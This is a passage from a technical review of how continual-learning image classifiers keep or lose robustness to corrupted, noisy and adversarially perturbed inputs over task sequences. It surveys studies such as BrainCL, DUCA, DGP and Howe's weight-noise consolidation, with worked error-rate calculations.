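Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy after every task under Gaussian noise and under frost. Every method was less accurate than on clean photographs, and BrainCL was the most accurate. It also did best across all 15 corruptions at two severities. But BrainCL finished 10.7 points ahead of DER on clean photographs, so it would have the same lead under noise if noise lowered both methods' accuracy equally. The paper shows the corrupted accuracies only as curves and does not report how far each falls below the clean accuracy.

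For the unprotected network and EWC, the clean accuracies are enough to estimate whether the noise drop grew or shrank. The unprotected network ended at 9.2% accuracy, so its final noise drop could be at most 9.2 points. After the first task, it was probably about 90% accurate, because a network that gets 90% of the newest classes right and none of the older ones would average 26.4% over the ten stages. Its noise drop at that point was probably well above 9.2 points, since a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet drops 38 points in Hwang and colleagues' tests, from 69.8% on clean photographs to 31.7% on ImageNet-C. The noise drop therefore almost certainly shrank for both the unprotected network and EWC, but only because forgetting left so little accuracy to lose.

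For replay, iCaRL, DER and BrainCL, accuracy on clean photographs stayed high enough that the drop in accuracy caused by noise could have grown or shrunk. A comparison between stages would also have to account for the increase from 10 classes to 100. Liu and colleagues trained a joint network at every stage, which is a suitable control if it is tested on the same corrupted photographs. The first task has only 500 test photographs, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and a small change in the drop would be hard to detect.

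Training on reconstructed photographs may also contribute to BrainCL's robustness. Compression removes some fine detail, so the network may learn not to rely on it, which would help with blur and JPEG compression. Training the other methods on the same reconstructions would test this.

Kundargi, Thopalli and Gokhale (2026), in *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning*, changed how often a network sees each new class during training. A language model first lists visual features of the class, such as a thick coat and round ears for a bear. Another tool identifies the features that the network's last layer already detects. Early in training on a task, classes that share more of these features appear more often. If training lasts $G$ epochs, the probability of drawing class $y$ in epoch $g$ is

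$$p_g(y) = (1-\lambda_g)\,\frac{w_y}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\lambda_g}{K}, \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{g-1}{G-1},$$

where $w_y$ measures how well the class matches what the network already detects and $K$ is the number of new classes. The preference fades steadily, and by the last epoch all classes are equally likely.

Kundargi and colleagues added this sampling to iCaRL and trained it on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with 2,000 stored images. They tested it after every task on three corruptions from CIFAR-100-C: contrast, frost and JPEG compression. At severities 1 and 3, guided sampling raised accuracy after most tasks, often by 3 to 5 points. At severity 5, the gain almost disappeared.

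Guided sampling raised final accuracy on clean images by only 1.2 points, from 49.4% to 50.5% (the difference was calculated before rounding). If the gains on corrupted images were typical of the last stage, guided sampling therefore reduced the accuracy lost to noise by about 2 to 4 points at severities 1 and 3, but increased it by about 1 point at severity 5.

With guided sampling, corrupted accuracy also fell more slowly over the sequence at low and moderate severities. Better retention of clean images does not seem to be the reason, because forgetting rose slightly, from 17.9 to 19.6 points. Guided sampling may therefore have slowed the growth of the noise drop, but it is unclear whether the drop was growing at all, since forgetting alone would make corrupted accuracy fall. The test used three corruptions, none of them noise, and *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time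 Adaptation* places all three in the middle difficulty group for CIFAR-100-C.

### Accuracy after the last task only

Four other studies report accuracy on corrupted photographs only at the end of training. Their results can show which method works best on corrupted photographs, but not whether that method lost more accuracy to noise as the number of tasks grew.

*LCA* (2026) adds a classifier-alignment method to an existing continual learner. The method raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, over 19 corruptions and five severities, by more than 2 points. It also gained 2.5 points on CIFAR-100-P, a related benchmark that measures how consistent a network's answers are when an image is shifted, rotated or made noisy.

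In *Dual Cognitive Architecture*, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2023) introduced DUCA, a system of three networks that learn together. One trains on ordinary photographs and another on outlines of the same photographs. The third, whose weights are a slow running average of the first network's, is the only one that classifies test images. They trained DUCA on CIFAR-10 in five tasks with 200 stored images. Its accuracy on uncorrupted images was 70.0%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary replay and 66.2% for CLS-ER, the best of the other methods.

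Gowda and colleagues then averaged accuracy over the 15 corruptions at each severity. DUCA was the most accurate at all five severities, and its accuracy fell more slowly than that of ordinary replay and CLS-ER as severity increased. The slower decline suggests that DUCA was less sensitive to corruption, in addition to being more accurate on clean images. Gowda and colleagues attribute this robustness to the outlines, but they tested each part's contribution only on clean images. In those tests, removing the outline network lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 points, while removing the averaged network lowered it by 5.4. Averaging the weights could therefore be just as important for robustness.

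In two studies from another group, the most accurate method on clean images was not the most accurate on corrupted ones. Khan, Rasool and Bouaynaya (2024), in *Adversarially Diversified Rehearsal Memory (ADRM)*, replayed stored CIFAR-10 images together with adversarially perturbed copies of some of them. With perturbed copies of a tenth of the stored images, ADRM's accuracy on clean images after nine tasks was 74.8%, compared with 80.6% for MEMO, a method that adds specialised layers for new tasks. But ADRM was the most accurate method under 15 of the 19 corruptions, including Gaussian and impulse noise.

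MEMO led ADRM on clean images by 3.9 points with two tasks, 5.3 with five and 5.8 with nine. For ADRM to overtake it on noisy images, MEMO's score must have dropped by more than that lead plus ADRM's own drop. Training for all the methods included images with varied brightness and contrast, so those two corruptions were not entirely new.

The same study shows that adversarial replay can reduce clean accuracy more as the number of tasks grows. Perturbing copies of the whole memory instead of a tenth of it lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points with two tasks, 4.4 with five and 9.4 with nine. The paper presents only one set of corruption curves. Testing all three sequences on corrupted images would have shown at least roughly how the accuracy drop from noise changes with the number of tasks.

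The group's earlier study, *Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool, 2022), compared what networks learn from robust and non-robust image features. Robust features still indicate the correct class after an adversarial perturbation, whereas changes too small for a person to notice can make non-robust features indicate the wrong one. The researchers trained networks on nine tasks, using versions of CIFAR-10 that emphasise one type of feature or the other and a large memory of 16,000 images.

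The network trained mainly on robust features had an average clean accuracy of 83.1%, against 88.2% for the one trained on ordinary images. It was nevertheless the most accurate under 12 of the 19 corruptions, so its noise drop there was at least 5 points smaller. The two networks that trained on or replayed non-robust features did worst under all 19. The study plots clean accuracy after every task, but not corrupted accuracy. (A later section covers measurements on Split CIFAR-10 of how the region of correct predictions around an image shrinks.)

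### One further stage of training

Fine-tuning a pretrained model is like adding one task to a sequence. Researchers can use it to compare the same model before and after the new training, but not to learn what happens over ten tasks.

Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The models had first learned from ImageNet, from the larger ImageNet-21K, or from captioned web images: 400 million collected by OpenAI, or two billion in a set called LAION-2B. All had then trained on ImageNet. In one experiment, Hwang and colleagues trained them for ten more epochs on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They tested them on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-V2, a set of new, uncorrupted photographs collected to resemble the validation set (accuracy in percent):

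| Original training data | ImageNet-C, before | ImageNet-C, after | ImageNet-V2, before | ImageNet-V2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 56.0 | 59.5 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| ImageNet-21K | 66.5 | 69.7 | 74.0 | 70.6 |
| OpenAI | 62.6 | 45.7 | 75.7 | 59.9 |
| LAION-2B | 63.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 59.4 |

The LAION-2B model lost 21.2 points on ImageNet-C, even though ImageNet-C consists of altered copies of the photographs it had just trained on. It classified 99.9% of the clean originals correctly, but because it had trained on them, that figure is a poor baseline for measuring how much noise lowers its accuracy.

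ImageNet-V2 is a better baseline, and the model lost 16.2 points there too. Most of the loss was therefore a general drop in accuracy on images outside the training set. The gap between ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C widened by 5.0 points for the LAION-2B model and by 1.1 for the OpenAI model. Both figures are probably too low as measures of the added sensitivity to corruption, because training on the clean originals should help a model recognise their corrupted copies. The same advantage may explain why the gap narrowed for the two models without web pretraining.

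An experiment with photographs of cars avoids this problem. Hwang and colleagues took models that classify an image by comparing it with written class names, and fine-tuned them on 196 types of car. They then tested the models on ImageNet's classes, using the clean validation photographs and ImageNet-C. LAION-100M and LAION-400M are smaller collections of web images. The last two columns, calculated from the accuracies, show the share of clean accuracy lost to corruption. All figures are percentages.

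| Original training data | Clean, before → after | Corrupted, before → after | Share lost, before | Share lost, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-100M | 52.5 → 43.9 | 27.3 → 20.8 | 48 | 53 |
| LAION-400M | 59.6 → 14.2 | 35.1 → 5.8 | 41 | 59 |
| OpenAI | 60.2 → 5.7 | 35.9 → 2.6 | 40 | 54 |
| LAION-2B | 66.6 → 6.8 | 41.6 → 2.9 | 38 | 57 |

The drop in accuracy caused by noise shrank for every model when measured in percentage points. For the LAION-2B model it fell from 25.0 points to 3.9, because the model could no longer classify most of the clean photographs correctly. As a share of clean accuracy, however, the drop grew for all four models.

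The LAION-100M model is the most informative because it kept most of its accuracy on clean photographs. In relative terms, its accuracy fell by 16% on clean photographs and 24% on corrupted ones. This is the best evidence in these studies that training on a new task can make old knowledge more sensitive to corruption as well as erase some of it. The difference is modest, though, and comes from one model and one added task.

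The damage depends heavily on how the model is fine-tuned. In their main experiments, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each of eight ImageNet variants in turn and tested it on the other seven. Some variants contained sketches, cartoons or unusual viewpoints. Another was ImageNet-C, so in that part of the benchmark they deliberately broke the rule against training on it. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the variants left out of training for two optimisers. SGD is plain gradient descent with momentum, while AdamW also adapts the step size for each weight.

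| Original training data | SGD, learning rate 0.001 | AdamW, learning rate 0.001 | AdamW, learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +1.3 | −30.5 | +1.7 |
| ImageNet-21K | −5.5 | −49.2 | −2.2 |
| OpenAI | −38.0 | −58.6 | −5.7 |
| LAION-2B | −38.1 | −56.1 | −4.8 |

With AdamW at the low learning rate, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1 and still reached 99.7% accuracy on the data it was fine-tuned on, so learning the new data did not require losing so much robustness. With SGD, however, lowering the learning rate only slowed the loss. Hwang and colleagues tried rates down to 0.00005 over 25 epochs, and the loss was still severe once the model had fitted the new data. The two web-trained models lost the most in every column. These averages cover several kinds of image change, so the effect of learning rate on ImageNet-C alone could be larger or smaller.

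Methods that keep the weights close to their original values also helped. For the LAION-2B model under SGD, EWC reduced the average loss from 38.1 points to 12.5, while learning without forgetting, which constrains outputs instead of weights, reduced it only to 33.9. Training just the last layer limited the loss to 2.0 points, but such models tend to learn the new data less well. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally left a loss of 21.6 points, and giving the original weights a 90% share of the average cut it to 2.4. Hwang and colleagues chose 90% using the test results, so the 2.4-point loss shows what is possible with the right mixture, and a researcher choosing without those results might do worse.

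## Tests with adversarial perturbations

Adversarial attacks provide the clearest evidence that training on new tasks can destroy robustness while leaving clean accuracy almost intact. In one experiment on permuted-MNIST, a network's accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 1 point on clean images and 73 points on attacked ones. Whether such a network would also do worse on noisy images depends on how closely errors on noisy images are linked to errors on attacked ones.

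### How random and adversarial errors are related

For a linear classifier, adversarial robustness exactly determines robustness to Gaussian noise. The smallest change that causes an error moves the image straight towards the decision boundary and has length $r = m/g$, the ratio of margin to gradient in the error formula. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ causes an error with probability $\Phi(-r/s)$.

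Suppose that $r = 1$ and $s = 0.5$. Noise across all 784 pixels has a total length of about 14, but it causes an error only 2.3% of the time because only the part that points towards the boundary matters. That part is typically 0.5, half of what an error requires. If later tasks halve $r$, the same noise causes an error 15.9% of the time.

Real networks are often close to linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a change in a random direction must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial change to cause an error, where $d$ is the number of pixels. This factor is 28 for MNIST. The proof covers nonlinear classifiers only if their boundaries are nearly flat. They also ran experiments that searched a limited set of random directions for the smallest change that caused an error. With about eight directions and a small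 convolutional network on MNIST, the length of this change averaged 1.05 times the prediction, with a standard deviation of 0.34 between images. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same $\sqrt{d}$ scaling for Gaussian noise, but for linear classifiers with random weights.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues found the level of Gaussian noise that caused errors 1% of the time for each photograph, then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the linear prediction, $r = 2.33s$, where $r$ is the distance to the nearest error and $s$ is the noise level. Individual images could be further off. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and PGD found one at 0.159.

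The two kinds of robustness did not always change by the same amount. Training on noisy images improved noise tolerance more than adversarial training did, while adversarial training produced the larger increase in distance to the nearest error. The adversarially trained network also deviated most from the linear prediction.

For any classifier, if noise of strength $s$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below 50%, at least half of the noisy images lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For example, an error rate of 2.3% at $s = 0.5$ gives a distance of 1. However, having an error very close to an image does not guarantee a high error rate under noise, because the region of errors can be so small that random noise almost never lands in it. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that a network's decision boundary usually looks far away in random directions but can be highly curved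 in others.

None of these experiments trained a network on tasks in sequence. Later tasks could bend the boundary as well as move it, which would make the linear prediction less accurate.

### Robustness lost over ten tasks

An ordinary network has almost no adversarial robustness to lose, so researchers first have to add a defence. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, mainly used input gradient regularisation, which penalises the network if its loss changes steeply with the pixels:

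$$\text{loss} + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x\,\text{loss}\rVert.$$

They combined this defence with several continual learning methods and trained each combination on ten tasks. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which does not need gradients. On permuted-MNIST, it could change each pixel by up to 0.08 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. The limits were 0.10 for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and 0.16 for PGD.

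The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, after the tenth task. The last two columns give the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the first nine tasks since the network learned them.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Loss, clean | Loss, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.8 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 66 | 75 |
| SI | 36.9 | 16.5 | 14.3 | 67 | 76 |
| EWC | 84.9 | 43.1 | 39.4 | 12 | 47 |
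| GEM | 96.4 | 75.5 | 12.1 | 1 | 73 |
| GPM | 97.2 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 1 | 11 |
| DGP | 97.6 | 81.2 | 81.6 | 1 | 1 |

All six started with similar robustness. Average accuracy under AutoAttack, inferred from the figures, was between 78% and 83% just after the network learned each task. The six differed in how much of that accuracy they later kept.

Gradient episodic memory (GEM), from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, uses stored examples to correct any update that would raise the loss on old tasks. It kept nearly all its clean accuracy, so forgetting explains only 1 of the 73 points it lost under AutoAttack. For elastic weight consolidation (EWC), forgetting explains 12 of the 47 points lost. Synaptic intelligence (SI) did no better than no protection. Ru and colleagues suspect that existing defences and continual learning methods interfere with each other during training.

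GEM's accuracy fell only to 75.5% under PGD, even though PGD could change each pixel twice as much as AutoAttack could. Later training probably left gradients that no longer pointed PGD towards the nearest errors, which would make the network look more robust than it was. A test with random noise would avoid this problem because it does not use gradients.

Ru and colleagues report accuracy averaged over tasks, not accuracy on each task, so their results don't show whether the first of the ten tasks lost more accuracy than the eighth.

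### Double gradient projection

GPM (gradient projection memory) protects a network's outputs on old tasks. DGP (double gradient projection), Ru and colleagues' method, also protects the input gradients.

Clean outputs alone are not enough to measure robustness, because a network can become more sensitive to noise while those outputs stay the same. Suppose a single linear layer has weights (2, 0, 0), and its margin on the image (1, 0, 0) is their dot product, 2. Training on a new task changes the weights to (2, 3, 0). The margin on the old image is still 2, but the gradient norm has grown from 2 to 3.6. At noise level $s = 0.5$, this raises the error rate from 2.3% to 13.4%.

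In a deeper network, let $X_l$ be the inputs that layer $l$ receives from the old task's images $X$, and let $\Delta W_l$ be the change in its weights. DGP aims to satisfy two conditions:

$$X_l\,\Delta W_l = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial X_l}{\partial X}\,\Delta W_l = 0.$$

If the first condition holds at every layer, each layer produces the same values as before, so the final output doesn't change and the same units stay active. The second condition then keeps each layer's response to small pixel changes the same, so by the chain rule the input gradient of the whole network also stays the same.

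The method works as follows:

1. Train the network on a task with the defence switched on.
2. Pass a sample of the task's images through the network and record the inputs to each layer. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, picks out the few directions that account for most of the variation. Store these directions.
3. Do the same for the way each layer's inputs respond to the pixels, and store those directions too.
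4. While training on the next task, remove from every weight update the part that lies along any stored direction.

GPM uses only the first set of directions. Neither method needs to keep the old images themselves.

The first layer can meet the second condition only if it is frozen because, as in the example above, any change to its weights changes the gradient. Freezing the layer made new tasks much harder to learn, so Ru and colleagues gave every task its own first layer, for all the methods. The network therefore needs a task label for each image. In their MNIST network, the first layer holds about three quarters of the weights that a task uses, so later tasks could change only the remaining quarter, but GEM still lost its robustness.

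Storing a response for every pixel would require very large matrices, so DGP sums the responses over all pixels and protects only the sum, which also weakens the guarantee. For example, a gradient of (1, 1) could become (3, −1), which has the same sum but is more than twice as long. To check that gradients stayed stable, Ru and colleagues measured the angle between old and new gradients on the first task. DGP kept their direction fairly steady, but the angle does not reflect their length, which matters just as much for robustness to noise.

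The benefit was smaller on photographs. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with changes of at most 2/255 per pixel, accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.6% for DGP and 34.4% for GPM. Clean accuracy was 48.0% and 53.7%, respectively. Ru and colleagues suggest that DGP learns less well here because it puts more directions off limits. (Their FGSM results on this benchmark are hard to interpret, because every method scored higher under attack than on clean images.)

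The attacks were also weaker than usual. At typical strengths, every method, including DGP, lost much of its robustness on a task after training on only two or three more. Ru and colleagues reduced the strength until DGP's advantage was clear, so DGP's near-perfect result on permuted-MNIST applies only to fairly mild attacks.

### Adversarial training with a small memory

Adversarial training, the most common defence, trains the network on perturbed images and recomputes them as the weights change. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, ICCV 2025) combined it with replay on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255.

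With 200 stored images in the class-incremental setting, adversarial training raised forgetting on clean images from 60.0 to 80.6 points and cut final clean accuracy from 48.8% to 28.2%. The same defence lowered a jointly trained network's clean accuracy by only 12.5 points.

Mi and colleagues explain this by noting that training lowers each wrong class's score in proportion to the probability the network gives that class. For example, a network learning ships might give a clean ship a 5% chance of being a cat, a class it learned earlier. If an adversarial change raises this to 40%, training pushes the "cat" score down eight times as hard. Stored cat images push it back up, but there are too few to offset this.

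Continual learning also weakened the defence. Joint adversarial training gave 50.9% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 17.9% for replay. Mi and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "gradient obfuscation": the network overfits the few stored images, so the gradients it uses to compute perturbations point in different directions from the joint network's. Storing 5,120 images brought the directions closer together and raised accuracy under attack to 27.3%.

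The term usually means that gradients are useless to an attacker, but they do not seem useless here. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 16.9%, almost the same as under PGD. If the gradients had been badly misleading, AutoAttack would probably have reduced accuracy much further than PGD, as it did for GEM on permuted-MNIST.

Mi and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. The first, logit calibration, subtracts a number from each class's score during training, and the number is larger for old classes than for new ones. This lowers the probability of "cat" on a perturbed ship, so training pushes the "cat" score down less. The number depends partly on how rare the class is in the training data. During the second task, each old class has about 100 stored images and each new class has 5,000, so rarity alone makes the number 3.9 larger for old classes. An adjustable constant increases this difference,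 and classes that have not appeared yet get the average number.

The second remedy changes which images the network stores. It computes a perturbation for each image in ten steps and counts how many steps produce an error. It keeps only images with fewer than five errors, because the others probably lie close to the decision boundary and represent their class poorly.

The results below are for the task-incremental setting, where the number of possible answers does not grow. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images. Accuracy is in percent, and drops from each task's best earlier score are in percentage points.

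| Training | Stored images | Clean | PGD | Loss, clean | Loss, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 200 | 84.5 | 44.3 | 10.2 | 36.9 |
| Adversarial training | 5,120 | 91.2 | 56.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| TRADES | 200 | 78.8 | 51.3 | 8.1 | 22.0 |
| TRADES with both remedies | 200 | 82.6 | 59.4 | 7.5 | 14.2 |
| Joint adversarial training | – | 94.8 | 74.6 | – | – |

As on permuted-MNIST, the network lost more accuracy under attack than on clean images in every sequential case. The remedies reduced the gap between the two losses from 13.9 to 6.7 points. This setting's gain under attack seems to come from choosing which images to store, since the paper's *Supplementary Materials* give 59.5% for that remedy alone.

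In the class-incremental setting, the remedies mainly improved accuracy on clean images. With TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 22.4% to 43.3%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 15.7% to 19.9%. The gap grew from 6.7 to 23.5 points.

Mi and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with the first attempt to adapt adversarial training to class-incremental learning, which used learning without forgetting and a large set of unlabelled images. Task-aware boundary augmentation (2023) stores images that PGD causes the network to misclassify and blends images from different tasks, so it favours the kind of image that Mi and colleagues leave out. FLAIR (2023) trains each new network to match the old one's outputs and to stay similarly insensitive to small changes. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) tested both methods on CIFAR-100 with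 perturbations computed on copies of the network from earlier stages. In one case, FGSM perturbations from an earlier copy still succeeded nearly half the time. A later section covers *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), which uses adversarial perturbations to guide training.

### When attacks and noise give different answers

A network can become less robust to adversarial attacks even when noise lowers its accuracy by the same amount as before. One reason is that most attacks limit the change to each pixel, whereas the effect of Gaussian noise depends on the length of the gradient.

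Suppose that a linear classifier has a margin of 2 and relies equally on 100 pixels, each with a gradient of 0.2. The gradient's length is 2, so noise with $s = 0.5$ causes an error 2.3% of the time. An attack has to change each of those pixels by 0.1, which is more than the limit of 0.08 that Ru and colleagues set for AutoAttack. Now suppose that later tasks spread the gradient over 400 pixels at 0.1 each. The gradient's length and the error rate under noise stay the same, but the attack now succeeds because it only has to change each pixel by 0.05.

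Robustness to noise can also fall while robustness to the attack stays the same. If the gradient then concentrates on 100 pixels at 0.4 each, the attack still requires a change of 0.05 per pixel, but the gradient doubles in length and the error rate under noise rises to 15.9%.

The strength of the noise also matters. If later tasks reduce the distance to the nearest error from 2 to 1, an attack that can move an image by 1.5 goes from failing to succeeding, but noise with $s = 0.2$ would cause almost no errors at either distance. In Han and colleagues' formal terms, adversarial robustness depends only on whether the probability of a correct answer under random disturbance is below 1, not on how far below.

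In experiments on single tasks, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks trained with 13 methods on seven datasets, including MNIST. Adversarial training usually improved accuracy under both attacks and random perturbations. Methods designed for random perturbations also did well against them and kept more accuracy on clean inputs than adversarial training, but they gave less protection against attacks. A network can therefore lose protection against attacks without losing its tolerance of noise.

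The random perturbations in *PRBench* stayed within a small distance of the image. Much larger changes can reverse the benefit of adversarial training, as salt-and-pepper noise did in Mu and Gilmer's test on MNIST.

Accuracy under attack is also a poor way to track an undefended network over time, because it may already be near zero. Mi and colleagues' jointly trained network without a defence had 0% accuracy under PGD, and Khan and colleagues' attacks on MNIST reduced some methods to nearly 0%. Such a network could become much more sensitive to noise without a visible change in this measure.

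Testing Ru and colleagues' networks on images with added Gaussian noise would directly measure their robustness to noise. The network trained with GEM would be the most informative, because its accuracy on clean images from old tasks barely fell.

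## Trials of training with noise and of replay

Researchers have tried to protect continual learners by adding noise during training, replaying old examples, or doing both. Most of these trials measured forgetting, not how much accuracy falls on noisy inputs. Of the trials below, only that of a method called MetaMix tested a continually trained network on corrupted images.

### What noise in the training images does

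Suppose a two-class network trains on an image with margin $m$ and an input gradient of length $g$, and each training step adds fresh Gaussian noise of strength $s$. If the noise is small and the margin changes almost linearly with the pixels, the average of the usual log loss is approximately

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) \;+\; \frac{s^2 g^2}{2}\,p\,(1-p),$$

where $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The first term is the loss on the clean image and the second is a penalty for fragility. Halving the gradient cuts the penalty to a quarter, and raising the margin from 2 to 4 cuts it to about a sixth. Training with noise therefore favours a larger margin and a smaller gradient, which are the two changes that make errors under noise rarer.

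The penalty applies only to images in the current training data, and reducing it can make the network less robust to noise on an old task. Suppose a linear classifier has weights (2, 2), and the old and new tasks each have one image, (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. Both images have a margin of 2. Noise on the new image penalises both weights, but only the second weight helps with the new task, so training shrinks the first. If the weights become (0.5, 2), the error rate at $s = 0.5$ falls from 7.9% to 2.6% on the new image but rises from 7.9% to 31% on the old one, although the classifier still gets the old image right without noise. In a deeper network, noise on new images may also do little to limit the gradient near old ones, because different hidden units are active there.

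Replaying old images with noise added would put the penalty on both tasks. Without replay, altering the current images can still help if the tasks are similar. In *Continual Adaptation of Visual Representations via Domain Randomization and Meta-learning* (2020), the classes stayed the same while the style of the images changed. Heavy random manipulation of the current images reduced forgetting of earlier styles, perhaps because some manipulated images resembled those styles. Random manipulation is very unlikely to recreate an old pixel permutation.

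### An optimal noise level in the weights

In *A Noise Optimum in Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, Howe (September 2026) looked for the noise level that best preserves old tasks without replay. Howe added noise to the network's weights, not to its input images or activations.

After each task, the method stores the weights and estimates their importance, as EWC does. During later tasks, weight $i$ changes according to

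$$dw_i = \Big[-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} - F_i(w_i-a_i) - \sigma^2 r_i(w_i)\Big]dt + \sigma\,dW_i .$$

The first term learns the new task, and the second is EWC's spring towards the old value $a_i$. The third is an extra pull in the same direction, whose strength grows with the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The last term is the noise itself. In the full version,

$$r_i(w_i) = \frac{\pi}{2b_i}\tan\!\left(\frac{\pi(w_i-a_i)}{2b_i}\right),$$

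so the extra pull grows without limit as the weight approaches a barrier at distance $b_i$ from its old value. Important weights have closer barriers. With little noise the extra pull is weak, and with a lot of noise the random changes overwhelm it, so a moderate level might work best.

Howe introduced the rule two months earlier in *Intrinsic-Noise Consolidation* (Howe, 2026). In the main test, Howe trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on domain-incremental split-MNIST, using eight random seeds. Retention, the average final accuracy on past tasks, rose from 57.4% without noise to 68.3% at $\sigma = 0.02$, then fell as noise increased further. EWC reached 59.1%, and MESU, the Bayesian method described earlier, reached 65.2%. Replay with 250 stored images did much better, at 83.0%. Guessing gives 50% on these tasks, so under the earlier correction, 68.3% accuracy means the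 network gets only about 37% of the answers right without guessing.

The September study chose the noise level on separate seeds, so that picking the best result would not inflate the gain, and still found a gain of 9.5 percentage points. It then replaced the extra pull with other forces while keeping the noise and the ordinary spring the same:

| Extra force on the weights | Change in retention on split-MNIST (points) |
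|---|---|
| Random direction at every step | −1.8 |
| One fixed wrong direction | −0.7 |
| Simple linear pull towards the old weights | +7.1 |
| Full pull with barriers | +9.5 |

The force has to point towards the old weights. Most of the gain comes from making it stronger as the noise increases, and the barriers add only a little.

This raises the question of whether the noise is needed at all. Howe's theory treats a new task as a steady push of size $u$ on each weight, against a total pull of strength $\theta$. The expected squared distance from the old value is then

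$$\frac{u^2}{\theta^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\theta}.$$

With a fixed pull, noise only increases this distance. If $\theta$ grows in proportion to $\sigma^2$, the first term shrinks as noise increases and the second stays constant. But the same formula implies that an equally strong pull without noise would keep the weights even closer. The comparison of forces doesn't test this, because every version included noise. MESU did best without added noise, and its retention did not differ significantly from that of Howe's rule.

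The best noise level also depended on the tasks. On rotated-MNIST, where each task turns the digits by a further fixed angle, the best level was $\sigma = 0.005$ for steps of 10° and $\sigma = 0.02$ for steps of 25°. The theory predicts that the best level rises with the step size, since larger rotations interfere more with old tasks, but the tests used too few noise levels to check the predicted rate of increase.

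On permuted-MNIST with ten tasks, noise reduced retention at every level. On rotated-MNIST with 8° steps, noise improved retention by 0.9 points. Retention was almost the same on the two benchmarks (62% for permuted-MNIST and 63% for rotated-MNIST), so milder forgetting does not explain the different results. Howe concludes that the benefit requires tasks with shared structure. Noise did not help when only some of the pixels were shuffled, whatever the proportion. At $\sigma = 0.02$, it lowered retention by 9.2 points with a quarter of the pixels shuffled and by 19.0 points with all of them shuffled. But partial shuffling also causes little forgetting, so this test can't show how much shared structure is enough.

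The evidence on sequence length comes from another benchmark, continual Yin-Yang, in which a network classifies points in a yin-yang pattern that rotates from task to task. A normalised measure of the benefit from the extra pull fell from 0.303 with eight tasks to 0.071 with 32. The total rotation was always 180°, so the step between tasks shrank from about 26° to 6°. The decline could therefore come from the longer sequence, the smaller steps or both.

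All these results concern retention, and the September study reports no test on noisy inputs. The July paper also added noise to the network's calculations as it processed each image, as happens on analogue chips, and again found that a moderate level gave the best retention. Pixel noise disturbs the same hidden units, so a network trained this way might tolerate noisy images better. In a single run on a real chip, the network retained an earlier task 15.6 points better than the control, but average accuracy was about the same because it learned new tasks less well.

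### Adding weight noise and removing it again

Xie, He and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Neural Variability for Deep Learning*, also add noise to the weights, but only while calculating each training step. The method draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $b$, calculates the gradient of the loss with the noisy weights, and applies the resulting change to the original weights:

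$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{t-1}+\epsilon_{t-1}).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Over many steps, this favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Training on a later task can then move the weights some distance before performance on the old task drops.

Xie and colleagues compared the method with Adam, a standard optimiser, on five permuted-MNIST tasks and on split-MNIST. The networks had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, $b$ was 0.03, and each result averaged ten runs. The split-MNIST network had separate outputs for each pair of digits. On both benchmarks, the network trained with weight noise kept higher accuracy on the first task and higher average accuracy over all tasks. Weight noise also improved EWC on permuted-MNIST. The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't give percentages.

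Training with weight noise could plausibly also make a network somewhat tolerant of noisy images. On a 0-to-1 brightness scale, the pixel values of a typical MNIST digit form a vector of length about 9, so weight noise with $b = 0.03$ changes the input to each first-layer unit by about 0.27. Pixel noise with $\sigma = 0.27$ has the same effect on a unit whose weight vector has length 1. However, pixel noise affects the units in a correlated way, while weight noise affects each unit independently. Xie and colleagues found better tolerance of noise in the weights of networks trained on photographs, but their continual learning tests used clean images.

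### Noise on both new and stored examples

In *Doubly Perturbed Task Free Continual Learning*, Lee, Oh and Chun combined noise with replay. Their method, DPCL, disturbs the network in two places and does not require the boundaries between tasks to be marked.

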